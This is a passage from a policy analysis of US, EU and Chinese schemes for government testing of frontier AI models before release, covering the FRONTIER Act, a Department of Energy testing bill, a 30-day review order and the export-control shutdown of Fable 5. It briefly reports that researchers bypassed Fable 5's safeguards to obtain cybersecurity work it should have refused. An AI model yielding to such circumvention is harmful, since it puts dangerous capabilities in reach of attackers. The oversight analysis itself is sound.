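The first covers companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would need a yearly compliance audit on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. The second covers companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These companies would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's protections were good enough and report at least every six months.

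The IVO would have much more independence than an Illinois auditor:

- It could ask for records, staff and systems, and would have to disclose any material limit on its access.
- Its report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over the text first.
- The government could see the unredacted version and review redactions that seemed too broad.
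- Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce earlier findings.

Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives the IVO a reason to be strict, which ordinary audit contracts lack. But the bill would also shield IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes a different reason to be strict. Developers would still choose which licensed IVO to use.

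The standard is vague. An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree. An administration could also cite such a judgement to revoke the licence of an IVO it disliked, though the bill provides for expert panels to advise on these decisions.

Models would not each have to pass these reviews, but a separate section provides a power to stop a model. An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could seek a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then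 go to court.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which sets much the same threshold for government action. Their complaint that more common harms are neglected applies here too, but the threshold for shutting down a company's main product should probably be high.

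The reviews would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, Commerce would have until about July to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO, so the system might not be working until the second half of 2028. The bill also includes little detail about the office that would run the system, a problem raised in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill's definitions describe the official in charge as someone "appointed by the Secretary".

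The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the bill. States object that the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets, so the 2028 audits might never happen.

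*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The current Congress ends in early January, so she will probably have to reintroduce it.

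### A testing programme at the Department of Energy

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing itself. It would create a programme at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over material on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

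This is the only US bill or law discussed here that makes government testing a condition of release. As introduced, it requires companies to take part but sets no passing score. The department would give the developer a formal report and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The department could probably still delay a launch by asking for more material, because a company that hadn't supplied it would not be in compliance. This bill also lapses when the current Congress ends.

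### The thirty-day review and the Fable 5 shutdown

The Trump administration has moved faster than Congress. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release. The order does not require licensing or approval, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives.

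Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as "voluntary in form" but backed by significant institutions. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified benchmarks that determine which models the order covers, so developers can't tell from a public rule whether their models are covered. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) reports that the order also provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These protect trade secrets but don't help the public learn what the government found.

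Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much older power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

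The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to do cybersecurity work it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of trying to get Anthropic to cooperate. The public account of why Commerce acted includes no government test. The terms of the settlement were private, but the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate on future models, among other things.

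At the end of June, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concluded that voluntary review worked as licensing in practice. A company that has seen a rival's product disappear in an evening will find it hard to refuse such a review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still called it a de facto licensing system in October. The administration had not published its framework, and Conner listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did stop them, that might help explain why AISI missed Mythos 5.1.

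The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, though two episodes in one month don't prove a settled policy. "Licensing" may even be too generous a term, since licence applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Four days before the shutdown, Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

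The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish its criteria for restricting a model and to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it acts. It also wants emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless the government has new evidence. The FRONTIER Act would allow longer orders, but federal officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act. That limit might have ruled out the June order, unless Commerce had given a different reason for it.

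### China's filing rules and the Paris Call

Since 2023, China has required checks on public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, as Carvao explains. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the regulator's officials also tested companies' models by putting batches of questions to them.

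This makes China the clearest example of a state that checks models before the public can use them. But the checks are part of a system of information control, and a model that gives politically acceptable answers may still be dangerous in other ways. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public, so a developer could use a very capable model internally without triggering them.

International commitments are much weaker. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the accord promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similarly qualified promises in their own safety frameworks. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

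### Should government testing be compulsory?

Under a voluntary system, a developer can withhold a model when a test would matter most, as Anthropic did with AISI in September. Mandatory testing would also apply to competitors, so a company would not lose time to a rival by cooperating. Carvao thinks the argument for mandatory testing is strongest for cyber capabilities, because the public gains nothing when someone discovers a dangerous one after launch. Downloadable weights strengthen the argument further, because nobody can recall them.

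In a government facility, officials could also test a system on their own machines with classified tasks, without showing those tasks to the developer. If they used the developer's interface, they would have to send questions based on secret intelligence through the company's servers, which they may not want to do.

Security is also one of the main objections. Before a government laboratory can run a closed model, the developer has to send it the weights, which creates another copy that could be stolen. A laboratory that held several companies' best models would be a very attractive target. National laboratories have long experience of guarding secrets, but AISI's July incident showed that a capable public body can still misjudge how to contain a model. Officials could avoid moving the weights by testing at the developer's site, if they were willing to bring their tasks there.

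Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, accepts government review if it takes "a few days or a few weeks". Thirty days is about half the usual gap between a leading company's releases. If the rule also covered updates, it would also delay versions with better safeguards.

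A fixed deadline would limit the delay, but an agency without enough staff might meet it by testing superficially. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded.

Political misuse is harder to guard against. An official who can block a product can demand other things in return for approval, or let a favoured company through. Before the shutdown, the Commerce Department had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, but the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk in March. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Homeland Security Newswire complains that a few people made the June decision behind closed doors, in response to reports the public had not seen. In the United States, compulsory approval may also raise a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech,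 but wants free-speech protections in any licensing system regardless.

Companies may tell CAISI less if they learn that what they disclose can lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council therefore proposes that the decision to review a model not depend on what companies volunteer. Under its proposal, CAISI would test models, and another part of the Commerce Department could impose restrictions only on a written finding from CAISI.

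Separating the power to test from the power to stop a release seems sensible, and it suggests that compulsory access matters more than a compulsory facility. A law requiring developers to give a public tester an early copy or a private endpoint would have prevented AISI's exclusion without giving the tester power over the launch. Someone else could then hold any power to stop a release, subject to published criteria, a time limit and a right to go to court. The FRONTIER Act has most of these features but lets the developer choose the tester. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill removes that choice but gives one department both the testing and considerable power over the launch.

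### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who hosts the test | Who picks the tester | Can it delay release? | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developer; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | Developer; the AI Office for its own evaluations | Not routinely; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Developer; Commission, subject to confidentiality |
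| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary | Developer or outside evaluator | Developer | Only through the developer's own risk decision | Mainly the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits pending until 2028 | Developer, for a review of documents | Developer | No | Developer, with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; voluntary for developers | No required test | Whoever commissions the work | No | No duty on developers to publish a test |
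| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Developer, with access for the IVO | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Only by emergency order | Developer, with redactions the government can review |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Pending | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Yes, until the developer complies | Department reports to the developer and Congress |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Government, by agreement | Government | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Nondisclosure terms apply |
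| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | In force; Commerce lifted the June order | No required test | Nobody | Yes, and they can shut off a released model | Commerce, at its discretion |
| China's 2023 rules | In force | Provider; the regulator also tests | Provider; the regulator for its own tests | Yes, for the public services covered | Mainly the regulator |
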